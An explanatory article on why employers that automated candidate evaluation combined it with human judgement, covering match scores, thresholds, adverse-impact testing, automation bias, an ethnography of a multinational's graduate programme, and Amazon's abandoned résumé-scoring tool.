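# Why employers that automated candidate evaluation went back to combining it with human judgement

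## How employers automate the evaluation of candidates

Automated candidate evaluation is the use of software to score, rank or reject job applicants based on their résumés, tests, games or interviews. Since the mid-2010s many employers have tried to automate this work, and a number of them ended up with a hybrid practice in which software output and human judgement both shape the decision. Some employers never removed people from the process, others kept a person who has little effect on decisions, and some are automating further.

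Employers automated largely because they received so many applications. Unilever, the consumer goods company, hired 30,000 people a year from nearly two million applications, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Talent Assessment and Selection* (Morelli, 2019). *Help Wanted* (Rieke and Bogen, 2018) traces the volume to the online job boards of the 1990s, which made applying so easy that employers received far more applications than before, many from unqualified people. Employers first adopted applicant tracking systems, which are databases that store and sort applications, and later added tools that evaluate the applicants.

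### From application to offer

Hiring is a series of small decisions, which Rieke and Bogen group into four stages: sourcing (finding people to apply), screening, interviewing and selection. Employers can use software at any stage.

A large company may use software at every stage of hiring, starting with the advertisement, which job boards and advertising platforms show to people they predict are likely to respond. Once someone applies, the employer's system breaks the résumé into fields such as past employers, dates and skills, and a model may compare these with the job description and assign a score. The candidate may then get a link to a test or a set of short games, which some employers use to rely less on grades and university names. Candidates who get further may record video answers to set questions for software to score. *Problematizing the role of artificial intelligence in hiring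 and organizational inequalities* (Hughes, Konnikov and colleagues, 2025) lists speech and body language among the things that hiring tools analyse. In newer products, a language model conducts the interview and generates the questions as it goes. A hiring manager normally chooses whom to hire and makes the offer, though some tools forecast what salary the candidate will want.

Rieke and Bogen observed that these tools rarely make the positive decision to hire, but "often automate rejections". At a ratio of applicants to hires like Unilever's, more than 98 applications in 100 end in rejection, so software that can only reject may still decide nearly every case. It is hard to establish how often it does so without human review. A 2026 poll by MyPerfectResume, *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, puts the share of employers whose software rejects some applicants before any human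 review at 65%. The company sells résumé help and stands to gain from applicants' worry, so the figure is an indication at best.

### Score and threshold

A scoring model is usually based on the employer's current employees. Suppose a company employs 400 salespeople and its managers rate 80 of them as outstanding. A vendor has all 400 play the games, and a learning algorithm searches for the combination of results that best separates the 80 from the rest. Morelli calls this kind of task classification; predicting a quantity, such as monthly sales, would be regression. A new applicant then plays the same games, and the model applies the same weights to her results to produce a score, such as 71 out of 100.

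That number is a match score, which measures how closely an applicant resembles a chosen profile, often that of the employer's top performers. One multinational used such a score in its graduate programme. A score of 71 means only that her results are more like those of the outstanding salespeople than the results of someone who scored 60. It does not mean she has a 71% chance of doing well in the job.

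Employers use a rule to decide which scores lead to rejection. The simplest rule is a threshold. If the employer sets it at 65, everyone who scores lower gets a rejection e-mail. Another rule is to pass on a fixed number of the top-scoring applicants. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes a model of this second type at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. The model uses the text of a job posting and a CV to predict a matching score for the pair, and a recruiter sees the top-scoring CVs. An applicant who scores 71 would pass a threshold of 65 whoever else applies, but would miss a top-20 list if 20 others scored 72. In both cases a person chose the cut-off, perhaps based on how many interviews the recruiters had time for, and the applicants just above and below it may hardly differ. Rieke and Bogen warn that scores and ranked lists can overstate such small differences.

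A score's meaning depends on what the model learned to predict, and the model can learn the wrong thing before anyone applies. If managers at the sales company overrate men, the 80 "outstanding" salespeople will include too many men, and the model will favour applicants who resemble them. Rieke and Bogen report that one résumé screening company found that its model treated the name Jared and a history of high school lacrosse as strong signs of success. Another employer wanted staff who would stay, and found that the best single predictor was how near they lived to work, which also correlated strongly with race. Deleting race or sex from the data does not solve this, because other variables carry much of the same information. Jobindex does not learn whom its clients hire, so it trained its model on whether candidates responded well or badly to jobs that recruiters suggested, a measure even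 further removed from job performance.

General-purpose language models let an employer score candidates without training a model on data about its own staff. The employer supplies a résumé and a job description and requests a score. Because no staff data ties the score to that employer's jobs, the employer has to show that the model works. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) argue in *Can AI Judge You?* that an organisation should delegate résumé screening to such models only if it has established that they can distinguish candidates by relevant qualifications.

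### What employers hoped for, and how many use the tools

Employers had four main hopes for the software. It would be faster and cheaper than recruiters. By Rieke and Bogen's figures, a typical US employer in 2018 took six weeks to fill a post and spent roughly $4,000 on each hire. The software would also be consistent, applying the same standard to every application. It would be less biased than people, whose prejudices in hiring are well documented. And it would predict better because it could use more information. According to Morelli, a traditional model built on questionnaires uses a dozen or so variables, while deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, can take in thousands.

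An employer can easily measure how quickly it hires. To check the claims about bias and prediction, it has to track the people it hired, compare groups, and ideally learn something about the people it rejected. Few employers seem to do this. SHRM, the US association for human resources staff, surveyed its panel in December 2025, and 56% of respondents said their organisations did not formally measure the success of their AI investments.

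The best recent figure for how common the tools are comes from the same survey, in which 27% of the HR professionals who responded reported AI in recruiting. That counts any use in recruiting, including parsing résumés, scheduling interviews and placing job advertisements, so the share whose employers let software evaluate candidates is presumably smaller. SHRM did not weight the panel to match employers at large, and it gives the sample as 1,908 people in one place and 1,722 in another. Some other published figures are much higher. In a Resume Genius poll reported in Bramwell's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, 79% of 1,000 US hiring managers said their companies used AI somewhere in hiring, but only 35% named screening or ranking applications. Applicants probably meet the tools more often than a count of employers suggests, because large employers are more likely to use them. In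 SHRM's survey, 60% of organisations with at least 5,000 employees used AI somewhere in HR, against 39% overall.

### Validity

Validity is how well a score predicts what it is meant to predict, usually job performance. In the United States, the working definitions come from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which are part of the regulations of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces federal law on job discrimination. The EEOC (2024) accepts three kinds of evidence. An employer can show that scores correlate with important elements of job performance (criterion-related validity), that the test is a fair sample of the work, such as a typing test for a typist (content validity), or that the test measures a characteristic that matters for doing the job well (construct validity). A model that learned from game results will generally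 depend on criterion-related evidence.

Under the same guidelines, evidence that justifies a pass/fail screen may not justify ranking candidates. The sales company, for example, might find that people who score above 65 outsell people who score below 65, but still have no grounds for preferring a candidate who scored 90 to one who scored 80.

Rieke and Bogen object that correlation is a poor guide to whether a model is fair. If managers overrate men, a model that also overrates men will correlate closely with their ratings. It will then pass the usual test of validity because it shares the managers' prejudice. This objection seems right, and it applies equally to recruiters, whom employers often judge by the same ratings.

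### Automation bias

A recruiter who reviews candidates after seeing their scores may not form an independent opinion, because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output and disregard evidence against it. A recruiter who sees "71" beside one name and "58" beside another may treat the gap as a measurement and give it more weight than the vendor intended. Overrides, which are human decisions that go against the software's recommendation, then become rare whether or not the software is right.

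Better software may make this worse. Kaya and Bogers cite a study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but, with higher-quality AI, did worse than inexperienced recruiters. This is called "falling asleep at the wheel".

### Adverse impact and the four-fifths rule

Adverse impact is a substantially lower selection rate for one group than for the group with the highest rate. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in the US guidelines, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.

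With invented numbers, suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 60 of the men and 42 of the women score above the threshold. The selection rates are 60% and 42%, and the ratio is

42% ÷ 60% = 0.70

which is below 0.80, so the threshold calls for scrutiny. Had 48 women passed, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80. The finding does not end the matter, because an employer can still defend the procedure by showing that it is valid.

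The four-fifths rule is crude, and the guidelines qualify it. With ten applicants in each group, if six men and four women pass, the ratio is 0.67, but one more woman passing would raise it to 0.83, so a low ratio from small numbers may mean nothing. A gap too small to break the rule can still count as adverse impact if it is significant both statistically and in practice. Under another provision, which affects employers that combine automated and human evaluation, the agencies will not usually examine the separate steps of a hiring process that shows no adverse impact overall. If 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women pass an automated step, and interviewers then choose ten of each, the overall selection rates are both 10%. Those equal rates don't show that 18 more women would have reached an interview if women had passed the automated step at the same rate as men.

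The rule's official standing is now in doubt. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded on 9 June that the guidelines, as the EEOC interprets them, rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. OPM, the federal personnel office, then removed references to them from its hiring regulations. In July the National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned final action on rescinding its guidelines in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The proposal later went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Experts consulted for *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'* (Maurer, 2026) still advise employers to test for adverse impact. Researchers also use the ratio outside American law. Kaya and Bogers apply it to Danish data but warn that it is only a rule of thumb and that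 what counts as acceptable may differ in the EU.

### How much is left to people

Kaya and Bogers borrow a scheme with three degrees of human involvement. With a human in the loop, a person takes part in each decision. For example, a recruiter opens every file, with the score beside it, and says yes or no. With a human on the loop, a person supervises the system, perhaps by checking each month's rejections, and steps in when something looks wrong. With the human out of the loop, the system sends rejection e-mails without anyone reviewing the decisions.

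A single hiring process can fit more than one of these descriptions. If an employer sets a threshold of 65 and has recruiters read every file above it, there is a human in the loop for an applicant who scores 71 but not for one who scores 64. An employer can truthfully report that people make all its hiring decisions even when no person reviews most of its applicants. A person can also review an application without influencing the decision, and European data protection law requires that the reviewer be able to change the outcome.

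Morelli advised employers in 2019 to pair the tools with human decision makers, and cited research in which algorithms combined with human judgement predicted performance better than human judgement alone. That comparison supports giving recruiters software, but it doesn't show whether an employer that already relies on software would evaluate candidates better by bringing recruiters back. Another reason to keep recruiters is that full automation may deter applicants. In a Pew survey that Morelli reports, three out of four respondents said they would not apply for a job where an algorithm made the hiring decision.

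"Going back to people" can mean several things. An employer may withdraw a tool and have recruiters do the work again. It may keep the tool but return one step to people, for instance by having a recruiter read the files of applicants just below the threshold. Or it may have planned to automate the whole evaluation but changed the plan before people were removed from the process. Many in the profession expect that last outcome in their own departments. In SHRM's survey, 72% of respondents thought non-technical barriers would prevent the complete automation of HR even if there were no technical barriers, and most of those cited the preferences of employees, managers and applicants.

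The documented cases differ in what the employer did, and so they support different conclusions. When an employer withdraws a tool, that is evidence against the tool or the publicity it attracted, but it shows little about whether recruiters choose better. When an employer returns one step of the evaluation to people, it shows more exactly where the problem was. When an employer never finishes a plan to automate, the reason may be cost, law or resistance inside the company as much as any fault in the scores.

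## A multinational's graduate programme: an ethnography of a hiring algorithm

In *Hiring Algorithms* (2019), van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman followed an unfinished attempt at automation from inside a large consumer goods company in Europe, which they call MultiCo. The company had almost 200,000 employees and annual revenues of more than $50 billion. Each year over 10,000 people applied for 100 places on its European graduate trainee programmes. In September 2018 it replaced its standard online tests, such as one of logical reasoning, with games from a vendor that the researchers call NeuroYou, and an algorithm scored the results.

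For this ethnography, the researchers observed hiring at MultiCo for 726 hours between October 2018 and April 2019, including 110 meetings and 27 selection events. They also held 32 formal and 18 informal interviews with candidates, HR staff, data scientists and NeuroYou's employees. They followed three groups inside the company: the HR team, which ran the selection; an AI team of data scientists and a People Analytics manager, which looked after the algorithm; and managers from the business units, who assessed candidates at selection events. The recruiters and managers were the domain experts, who knew the work the software was meant to do.

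### What MultiCo wanted from the software

MultiCo's HR team wanted fairer decisions, free of assessors' personal bias, and expected them to bring in a more varied group of trainees. HR staff were already working towards this without an algorithm. They took résumés away before selection events, trained assessors about unconscious bias, and challenged managers who rejected someone for poor "cultural fit" but couldn't explain what they meant. Managers joked about the "bias-police" but mostly went along. One admitted to his panel that he had shut out a polite, old-fashioned British candidate as soon as the man walked in, and invited the others to argue with him.

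In spring 2017 the HR team began to consider software, partly because the company was digitising all of its HR work. That summer the HR director brought in the People Analytics manager to help, and MultiCo then chose NeuroYou, which promised in its documents to "eliminate bias" and ensure accuracy and consistency. HR staff were already trying to control bias, so their process was harder for the algorithm to improve on than managers' gut feeling would have been.

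Van den Broek and colleagues give thin evidence for their claim that everyone at MultiCo shared one idea of fairness until the software arrived. They began observing in October 2018, after the launch, and they illustrate the earlier period with selection events that took place when the software was already running. Staff may well have disagreed about fairness in 2016, when no researchers were there to record it.

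### How MultiCo and NeuroYou built the model

In autumn 2017 HR managers asked more than 350 candidates for the trainee programmes, and 40 employees whose appraisal scores marked them as top performers, to play the games and record a video interview. The games were supposed to measure cognitive skills such as switching between tasks, social traits such as assertiveness, and emotional skills such as recognising expressions. In the videos people gave short answers to questions about themselves, and the software extracted data on their words, intonation and facial expressions. NeuroYou offered to assess more than 150 skills and traits in all.

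The AI team then built the hiring algorithm from these results. The algorithm identified the top performers' traits, compared each new candidate's traits with theirs, and expressed the overlap as a match score. Staff took a score of 95 to mean that a candidate matched the top performers' traits by 95% and would very probably succeed at MultiCo. The prediction of success depends on whether those traits were related to the top performers' success.

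Forty people are not many from whom to learn a pattern across 150 traits. Suppose that none of the traits had any connection with performance. An analyst who tested each one separately at the usual 5% level would still expect to find

150 × 0.05 = 7.5

traits that distinguished the top performers by chance. The usual protection is to try out the model on people it has not learned from, and van den Broek and colleagues do not report whether anyone did. The problem is worse if MultiCo had a separate model for each of its four trainee programmes, since that would leave an average of ten top performers for each.

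The top performers were established employees, while the other 350 people they were compared with were candidates. The model may therefore have partly learned the difference between people with some years of work experience and people fresh from university.

The pilot showed that assessors tended to choose the more extraverted candidates, yet the top performers were less extraverted than the average employee. The HR team repeated this finding at every final panel. HR managers took it as evidence of bias and concluded that assessors were not always judging candidates on what made people successful.

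They may have been right about the bias. If assessors favour extraverts and extraversion makes no difference to the work, a quiet applicant has to be better than a talkative one in other respects to get in, so the quiet people on the staff will on average be better at their jobs. That would produce the pattern the pilot found, but it would not make quietness a sign of talent among applicants, who have not yet been through that selection. An algorithm that learned from the staff to prefer quiet people would therefore also be biased, in the opposite direction. With only 40 top performers, the whole difference may also have been chance.

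### The steps that people kept

The selection process that MultiCo launched had four steps, and the HR team decided to involve people in all of them.

| Step | What the candidate did | Who evaluated the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Games | Played NeuroYou's games online | HR team, using the match score |
| Video interview | Recorded answers to set questions | HR professionals, scoring communication skills on a standard form |
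| In-house day | Took part in role plays and a structured interview | Junior managers, scoring social skills on a standard form |
| Group panel | Appeared before a panel | Senior managers, who made the final decision |

The HR team thought a fair process needed a human in the loop, because a person could correct a wrong result. It also thought the software's recommendations from the video interviews were not yet reliable, so its own staff scored the answers. MultiCo therefore never handed the whole evaluation to software, and is not quite an example of an employer that automated and then turned back. After the launch, it gave people back only some discretion over how to use the score.

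At first, the HR team had little discretion at the games step. The AI team calculated a threshold from the pilot results, and at weekly meetings the HR team went through the candidates' scores and rejected those who fell below it. A person made each rejection, but anyone following the rule would have rejected the same candidates as a program. The paper does not give the number of candidates rejected at this step, but it was presumably most of them, since there were more than 10,000 applicants and every in-house day required managers' time.

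The software also influenced the later steps. HR required managers to use its output in their assessments, and showed senior managers word clouds of each candidate's dominant traits. HR staff helped them turn the traits into questions. For a candidate whose cloud featured "emotionality", a manager might ask whether emotions had ever got in the way. The senior managers on the panel had seen the algorithm's description of a candidate before they formed their own opinion, so their verdict was not an independent check on it.

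It is unclear whether the HR team kept to its decision about the video scores. One recruiter later mentioned a threshold of at least 86% for video interviews, and another staff member mentioned a candidate's video score of 69. Those numbers could have come from the algorithm or from the recruiters' own forms.

### A threshold that did not suit every programme

Van den Broek and colleagues analyse the disputes that followed using the psychologist Gerald Leventhal's criteria for what makes people regard a decision process as fair. The process should treat everyone consistently, suppress personal bias, use accurate information, allow corrections, represent the interests of the people affected, and be compatible with ethical values. MultiCo's HR team had at first talked mainly about bias. NeuroYou then promised accuracy and consistency, and keeping people in the process made corrections possible.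 Consistency and correction are hard to combine, because a recruiter who corrects one applicant's result treats that applicant differently from the others.

The HR team adopted a single fixed threshold for consistency. This soon caused problems because MultiCo ran four programmes across ten European locations, and some attracted far fewer applicants than others. As an invented example, suppose the threshold lets through one applicant in ten, and a programme needs five candidates at the later steps for every place. A popular programme with 3,000 applicants for 20 places gets 300 candidates when it needs 100. An unpopular one with 400 applicants for 20 places gets only 40, so its managers cannot fill all their posts.

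Recruiters therefore began to adjust the threshold. For the management programme in Germany, where MultiCo had a strong reputation, they required a score of at least about 85%. For the supply programme in the UK they accepted lower scores, and one recruiter explained that the threshold depended on how picky they could be. This is a sensible way to fill posts, but it means that a rejection may reflect the number of rivals rather than the applicant's suitability. An applicant who scored 80% might fail in Germany and pass in Britain.

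Recruiters also made exceptions for individuals, some to do with language or educational background and others personal. They would say "If it's one percent difference, you can just move her forward" or "Can we give him a chance?" That was reasonable for so small a gap, but moving forward everyone who was one point short would only have lowered the threshold by a point, and the next applicants down would have had the same complaint. If recruiters moved only some of them forward, they had to choose which ones, and that brought back the personal judgement the HR team had hoped to restrain.

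The HR manager was alarmed and asked the AI team to work out different thresholds to suit each programme's situation, and to keep them fixed for the whole recruitment cycle. Her proposal would have dealt with the shortage of applicants through a rule that everyone could know in advance, but it didn't settle what to do about a candidate who was one point short.

### Objections from candidates and managers

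Some candidates objected to the games because they did not recognise themselves in the description the software produced. One was so upset that he demanded that MultiCo delete his data, which it did. Others felt they had just been playing a game and had no chance to show what they could do.

Some candidates tried to beat the system. HR staff encouraged candidates to play naturally because the games were "impossible to fake", but one candidate told the researchers how two people could cheat at a memory game by photographing the figures. Others opened a second account with a new e-mail address and played again. Recruiters caught one man who had a very low match score on his first attempt and high scores on his second, and rejected him because he had gained an unfair advantage.

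That was a reasonable way to treat him, but it should also have made the HR team worry about the score. A person's lasting traits do not change from a very poor match to a good one between two attempts. Either practice or help can raise the score a great deal, or the score varies widely by chance. Both limit how well it can predict anything. In standard test theory, the correlation between a test and job performance cannot exceed the square root of the test's reliability, which is roughly the correlation between two sittings. If the reliability is 0.5, the correlation with job performance can be at most about 0.71, and if it is 0.25, at most 0.5. One man's retake is too little to estimate the games' reliability, but MultiCo could have estimated it by having a few hundred people play twice.

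The managers' complaints were harder for the HR team to deal with. A sales manager wanted to hire his intern, who had scored 30% on the test and so could not go further. The intern took it calmly, saying that the result meant he could not concentrate, which was "kind of true", and that he was lucky the internship had not required the test. The manager was furious. He had watched the intern succeed at the work, and he argued that human assessment "should be leading" when it conflicted with the test score. The HR team defended the need for consistency.

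The manager probably knew more about this one intern than the games could reveal. But the case is much weaker as evidence about the algorithm, because any imperfect test turns away some good people, and managers have no reason to complain about the poor candidates it screens out. A manager's confidence isn't a safe guide either, since managers' exceptions to test scores have led to worse hires at some other employers.

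Other managers objected to consistency itself. One senior manager expected less diversity because MultiCo would hire "more of the same profile", and another feared that it was "cloning people". The HR team had been telling them that the software would increase diversity. Both claims could be true. People selected for their closeness to one profile will resemble each other in the traits it covers, but they may differ more than before in sex, nationality or background if assessors had previously favoured people like themselves. The paper gives no selection rates by sex or nationality, which matter in adverse-impact audits such as the one at pymetrics, another vendor of hiring games. Greater diversity was the HR team's original reason for wanting the software, but without those rates we cannot tell whether MultiCo's trainees became more diverse.

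Several managers reacted by looking for qualities that they thought the games did not measure. One, worried about getting only leaders, always checked whether a candidate who took the lead also let others speak. This is a good use of an assessor, who adds little by repeating what the score already covers. It also made the managers' verdicts more likely to differ from the scores.

### Offers that the score did not predict

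Several months after the launch, the AI team discovered that one group of candidates had advanced to the next step without being screened by the algorithm. Recruiters had started using the algorithm at different times, and one had used the wrong one for a week. The People Analytics manager was unhappy because she had wanted to compare candidates from before and after the algorithm's introduction, and these inconsistencies had contaminated her data.

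An employer that wants to know whether low scorers are really worse has to let some of them through, and MultiCo had done so by accident. The HR team learned that some candidates had received offers when the algorithm would have predicted that they wouldn't. One of them was the only person to get an offer for the sales programme in Spain. He had scored 83 on the game and 69 on the video, and by the time the HR team discussed his case, recruiters would have rejected him. An HR professional concluded that a candidate's success was unpredictable.

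A handful of cases cannot support that. An offer also reflects only the assessors' opinion of a candidate, and this candidate declined his, so MultiCo never learned how he would have done in the job. Comparing the offer rates of high and low scorers in the unfiltered group would have been more useful, though even that would have measured only how well the score predicted the assessors' decisions.

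The argument peaked in spring 2019, when the People Analytics manager presented, with some pride, results showing that assessors had rejected candidates with match scores as high as 92%. The HR manager asked whether the AI assessment worked. The People Analytics manager replied, "You mean, does the human assessment work?" The HR manager accepted that either could be at fault but said the two clearly did not match.

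### Why MultiCo could not tell which was wrong

Neither manager could have proved their case with the information MultiCo had. If the 92% scores were accurate, the assessors had rejected candidates who would have made excellent trainees. If the assessors were right, those candidates would have struggled in the job and their scores were misleading. MultiCo couldn't tell which was true because the candidates never worked there. It also couldn't tell how the applicants whom recruiters rejected after the games would have performed. The intern who scored 30% is the only rejected applicant in the study whose work anyone at the company had seen.

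Except for the group that skipped the filter, MultiCo could observe the work only of people who had passed both the algorithm's scoring and the assessors' review. If those trainees did well, the AI team could credit the algorithm and the managers could credit their panels, and the results would fit either explanation.

MultiCo could have checked whether the trainees with higher scores did better than the trainees with lower ones, but this is a weak test once the low scorers have gone. Suppose that the score has a correlation of 0.4 with performance among all applicants, which would make it a useful test, and that only the top tenth of scores get through. If scores follow a bell curve, their spread within that top tenth is about 0.41 of the spread among all applicants. The standard formula then gives the correlation among those who remain:

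(0.4 × 0.41) ÷ √(1 − 0.4² + 0.4² × 0.41²) ≈ 0.18

If the score were worthless, a group of 100 trainees would still show a correlation at least that far from zero 7 or 8% of the time by chance. MultiCo could have had a good test without finding convincing evidence that it worked.

When the observation ended in April 2019, it was too early even for this. The software had been live for about seven months, so its first trainees could not have had much of a record. Any later record would probably have consisted of appraisals like those MultiCo had used to identify its top performers. If the trainees' own managers wrote these appraisals, the evidence would have come from one side of the dispute.

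The games and the assessors may also both have been working properly. The HR manager who remarked that the two sets of scores were not matching assumed that they should have matched. But the games measured traits such as task-switching, while the assessors scored communication and social skills, and some deliberately looked for what the games left out. A candidate could therefore do well with one and poorly with the other. Everyone who reached the panel by the normal route had also already scored well, so the difference between a 92 and an 87 may have meant very little by then.

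MultiCo had no evidence that its assessors chose better than the score, or that the combination chose better than either. To find out, it could have let through a random sample of candidates whatever their scores, hidden the scores from the assessors, and compared the performance of everyone it hired a year or two later. It would have had to hire some people it expected to do badly and turn away higher scorers to make room for them. It would also have had to hire some candidates the assessors rejected, to learn how they performed. An HR team that had promised everyone a consistent process would have found this difficult to defend. MultiCo kept its assessors for other reasons, chiefly a belief that a fair process needs people who can correct it.

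### How developers and experts learned from each other

*When the Machine Meets the Expert*, a 2021 article in MIS Quarterly, reports a two-year ethnography of developers building a machine-learning system for hiring at a large international organisation. Machine learning is appealing because an algorithm may find something in the data that experts have missed. A developer who believes this will want to keep recruiters' opinions out of the system, since a model that only repeats them adds nothing. But an employer will not use a system that ignores how it hires and what its jobs require, and its recruiters and managers are the people who know these things.

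The developers in the study initially aimed to get experts "out the loop". They went back and forth between excluding the experts' knowledge from the system and including it, and eventually they and the experts arrived at a hybrid practice that relied on both the system and the experts' knowledge. The article attributes this outcome to mutual learning. Working closely with the technology led developers and experts to reflect on how each group came to know things, which prompted the developers to change what they let into the system.

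The organisation was very probably MultiCo. *Artificial Intelligence at Work*, van den Broek's doctoral thesis (2022), draws on a single three-year ethnography of a hiring vendor and its main client, and I infer the identification because that description fits NeuroYou and MultiCo. If so, the conference paper, journal article and thesis all report one case observed by one team, so they are not independent evidence. The case is also unusual. MultiCo had a famous name, about 100 applicants for every place, and the resources to have senior managers interview the finalists. An employer that has to fill 500 warehouse jobs by next month would face different disputes, and might never learn what its managers thought of the scores.

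If the sites are the same, several episodes from the 2019 paper illustrate the movement between excluding expertise and including it, among them the choice of training data. NeuroYou's games were meant to restrain subjective judgement by measuring people without the opinions of recruiters or managers. But MultiCo had to tell the algorithm which employees were good, and it did so with appraisal scores, which are usually managers' judgements.

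The threshold changed in a similar way. The AI team calculated it from the pilot results, without considering what recruiters knew about the popularity of each programme. Recruiters first applied that knowledge by making exceptions, and then the HR manager asked the AI team to build it into the thresholds. *'Drop your ML tools'* (Karacic, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain why the developers could not simply have asked for this information at the start. It describes a view among researchers that expertise is embedded in the setting where the expert works, and so is more than knowledge that a developer can draw out of someone's head. If the AI team had asked a recruiter for her rules in 2017, she might not have thought of the British supply programme. She noticed the problem when she had a threshold to apply and too few candidates above it.

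Experts also learned from the software. The pilot's finding about extraversion impressed senior managers, who wanted to play the games themselves. One said such results helped them challenge their own biases. But in the intern's case, the HR team excluded the manager's knowledge and defended the rule.

Some of this may not have been learning. Developers, recruiters and managers certainly adjusted to each other, but nobody at MultiCo had results from the job to check the predictions against. When recruiters adjusted the threshold, they may have added good sense about the labour market or their own preferences about candidates, and the AI team could not separate the two.

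### HR's gain at the managers' expense

A hybrid practice can combine software with some people's judgement while pushing aside the judgement of others. Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2024) found in *Hiring algorithms* that HR professionals saw the hiring tool as an opportunity to raise their position rather than a threat to their expertise. The tool could increase their influence over managers who valued its output, but more and more of their work went into supporting the algorithm, and they risked losing the chance to develop and use their own skills. This fits the events at MultiCo, where HR staff had made their name by challenging managers to explain their rejections. After the launch, they were also reviewing scores against thresholds, explaining word clouds and looking out for second accounts.

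A later article, *Is There Fairness in AI?* (van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2025), is more pessimistic about what happened to the experts. It studied the HR department of a large international company and found that introducing AI crowded out the experts' own ways of being fair in favour of HR's. HR's professional duty to ensure fairness gave it grounds to defend the algorithm, and the algorithm's procedures gave HR a visible way to carry out that duty. A manager who questioned a score could therefore appear to be questioning fairness.

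This is hard to reconcile with the hybrid practice described in the 2021 article, in which software and expertise depended on each other. The articles may differ because they examined different parts of the process. Developers needed the experts while building the system and incorporated some of their knowledge. Once the system was in use, HR controlled the procedure and could require managers to follow it.

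People elsewhere have also changed what they mean by fairness when they adopt such tools. King's Business School's *Study finds fairness concerns in AI hiring are often reframed as risks* (2026) describes research into how 41 technology experts, HR professionals, AI companies and advisers talked about AI in hiring. The researchers found that HR leaders and AI companies could appear cautious while treating questions of fairness as legal and reputational risks to manage. That study is about what people said, whereas the researchers at MultiCo also watched what people did. The HR team at MultiCo mostly came to treat fairness as consistency, and the sales manager lost his intern as a result. Senior managers still made the final choice of trainees, but HR had already rejected most of the people they might have chosen.

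## Résumé scoring: Amazon's abandoned tool and today's language models

Amazon began with a more ambitious plan than MultiCo's. In 2014, a team at its Edinburgh engineering office started building software to find and rank candidates. One person familiar with the project said the goal was an engine that would take 100 résumés and pick the five people to hire. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. Dastin (2018) reported the story for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, based on anonymous accounts from five people familiar with the project. Amazon declined to discuss the tool's problems, so those accounts are most of the evidence.

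### How the scorer came to mark women down

The team grew to about a dozen people and built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location. It trained them on résumés sent to Amazon over ten years and taught each model to recognise some 50,000 terms. The tool gave candidates one to five stars, much like the ratings for products on Amazon's website.

By 2015 Amazon had realised that the scores for software developers and other technical posts favoured men. The tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Dastin attributes this to the old résumés, most of which came from men.

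That may be only part of the explanation, because it depends on what the models were predicting, which Dastin does not specify. Suppose Amazon had 1,000 old résumés, 150 of them from women, and 30 of those women mentioned a women's club or team. If a model predicted who got hired, and Amazon had hired one in ten applicants of each sex, then about 3 of the 30 got jobs. That is the same rate as everyone else, so nothing in the data would lead the model to mark down the word "women's". The model would mark it down if women had been hired at a lower rate than men, perhaps because interviewers underrated them. But if the model scored how closely a résumé resembled those of past applicants, the word could count against a candidate just for being rare. Adding more résumés from women would make the word less rare, but it would not correct a model that had learned from biased hiring decisions.

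Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to these terms, but Dastin's sources said the models might still discriminate in other ways. One said the models favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Someone listing forbidden words would be unlikely to think of "executed", and there were about 50,000 terms to check. Comparing men's and women's scores would have been a better test than inspecting the vocabulary, though it would not have removed the problem.

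### Why Amazon closed the project

People usually remember the tool for its bias, but it also often recommended unqualified candidates for all kinds of jobs. According to Dastin's sources, Amazon shut down the project when its results were almost random and executives had lost hope in it.

The tool's design may explain this. Its models gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants listed, such as writing code in various languages. That makes sense for choosing among qualified programmers, since a skill they all have can't distinguish them. But without a separate check on minimum requirements, a candidate who can't program could score well by using verbs the models favored. The risk of mistaking chance patterns for meaningful ones was also greater than with MultiCo's 150 traits, because there were 50,000 terms and splitting the data among 500 models left fewer résumés for each.

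Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations when searching for new hires but never relied on them alone. Amazon said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the recommendations. Both accounts could be true if recruiters used the recommendations to find people and then evaluated them in the usual way, though the recommendations could still have influenced whom they considered.

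In either account, recruiters were still making the decisions when the project ended, so Amazon gave up on a plan to automate rather than going back to human judgement after automating. It kept a much reduced version of the software for chores such as deleting duplicate profiles, and one source said a new team in Edinburgh was already trying automated screening again, this time with a focus on diversity.

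### Amazon's later tools

By 2021 Amazon had a system called Automated Applicant Evaluation. According to Analytics India Magazine, a team in the HR division named Artificial Intelligence Recruitment worked on it. In late 2022, ERE's *Why Is Amazon Encouraging Recruiters to Resign?* described an internal paper about the system that the news site Recode had obtained. The system compared applications with the résumés of high-performing employees and sent the closest matches for certain corporate and warehouse jobs straight to an interview, without a recruiter. Amazon was offering buyouts to hundreds of recruiters at the time, but ERE warned against linking the buyouts to the system, since a company laying off thousands of people needs fewer recruiters anyway.

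The internal paper claimed "precision comparable to that of the manual process" and no evidence of adverse impact. Precision is the share of selected people who turn out to be good choices, and it does not count the good people a system misses. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants would do well. Recruiters who pick 50 people, 30 of them good, have a precision of 60%. Software that picks 10 people, 6 of them good, has the same precision but finds only 6 of the 100 good applicants.

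In its public account of its hiring tools, Amazon says that for some types of roles machine learning identifies candidates who can move forward without waiting for a recruiter to review their résumés, and that recruiters review all the others. Rieke and Bogen found that hiring software often automates rejections, but as Amazon describes its software, it automates only the decision to advance a candidate. Being passed over by the software therefore matters less, though it may still put an applicant at a disadvantage if the fast-tracked candidates fill the interview slots first.

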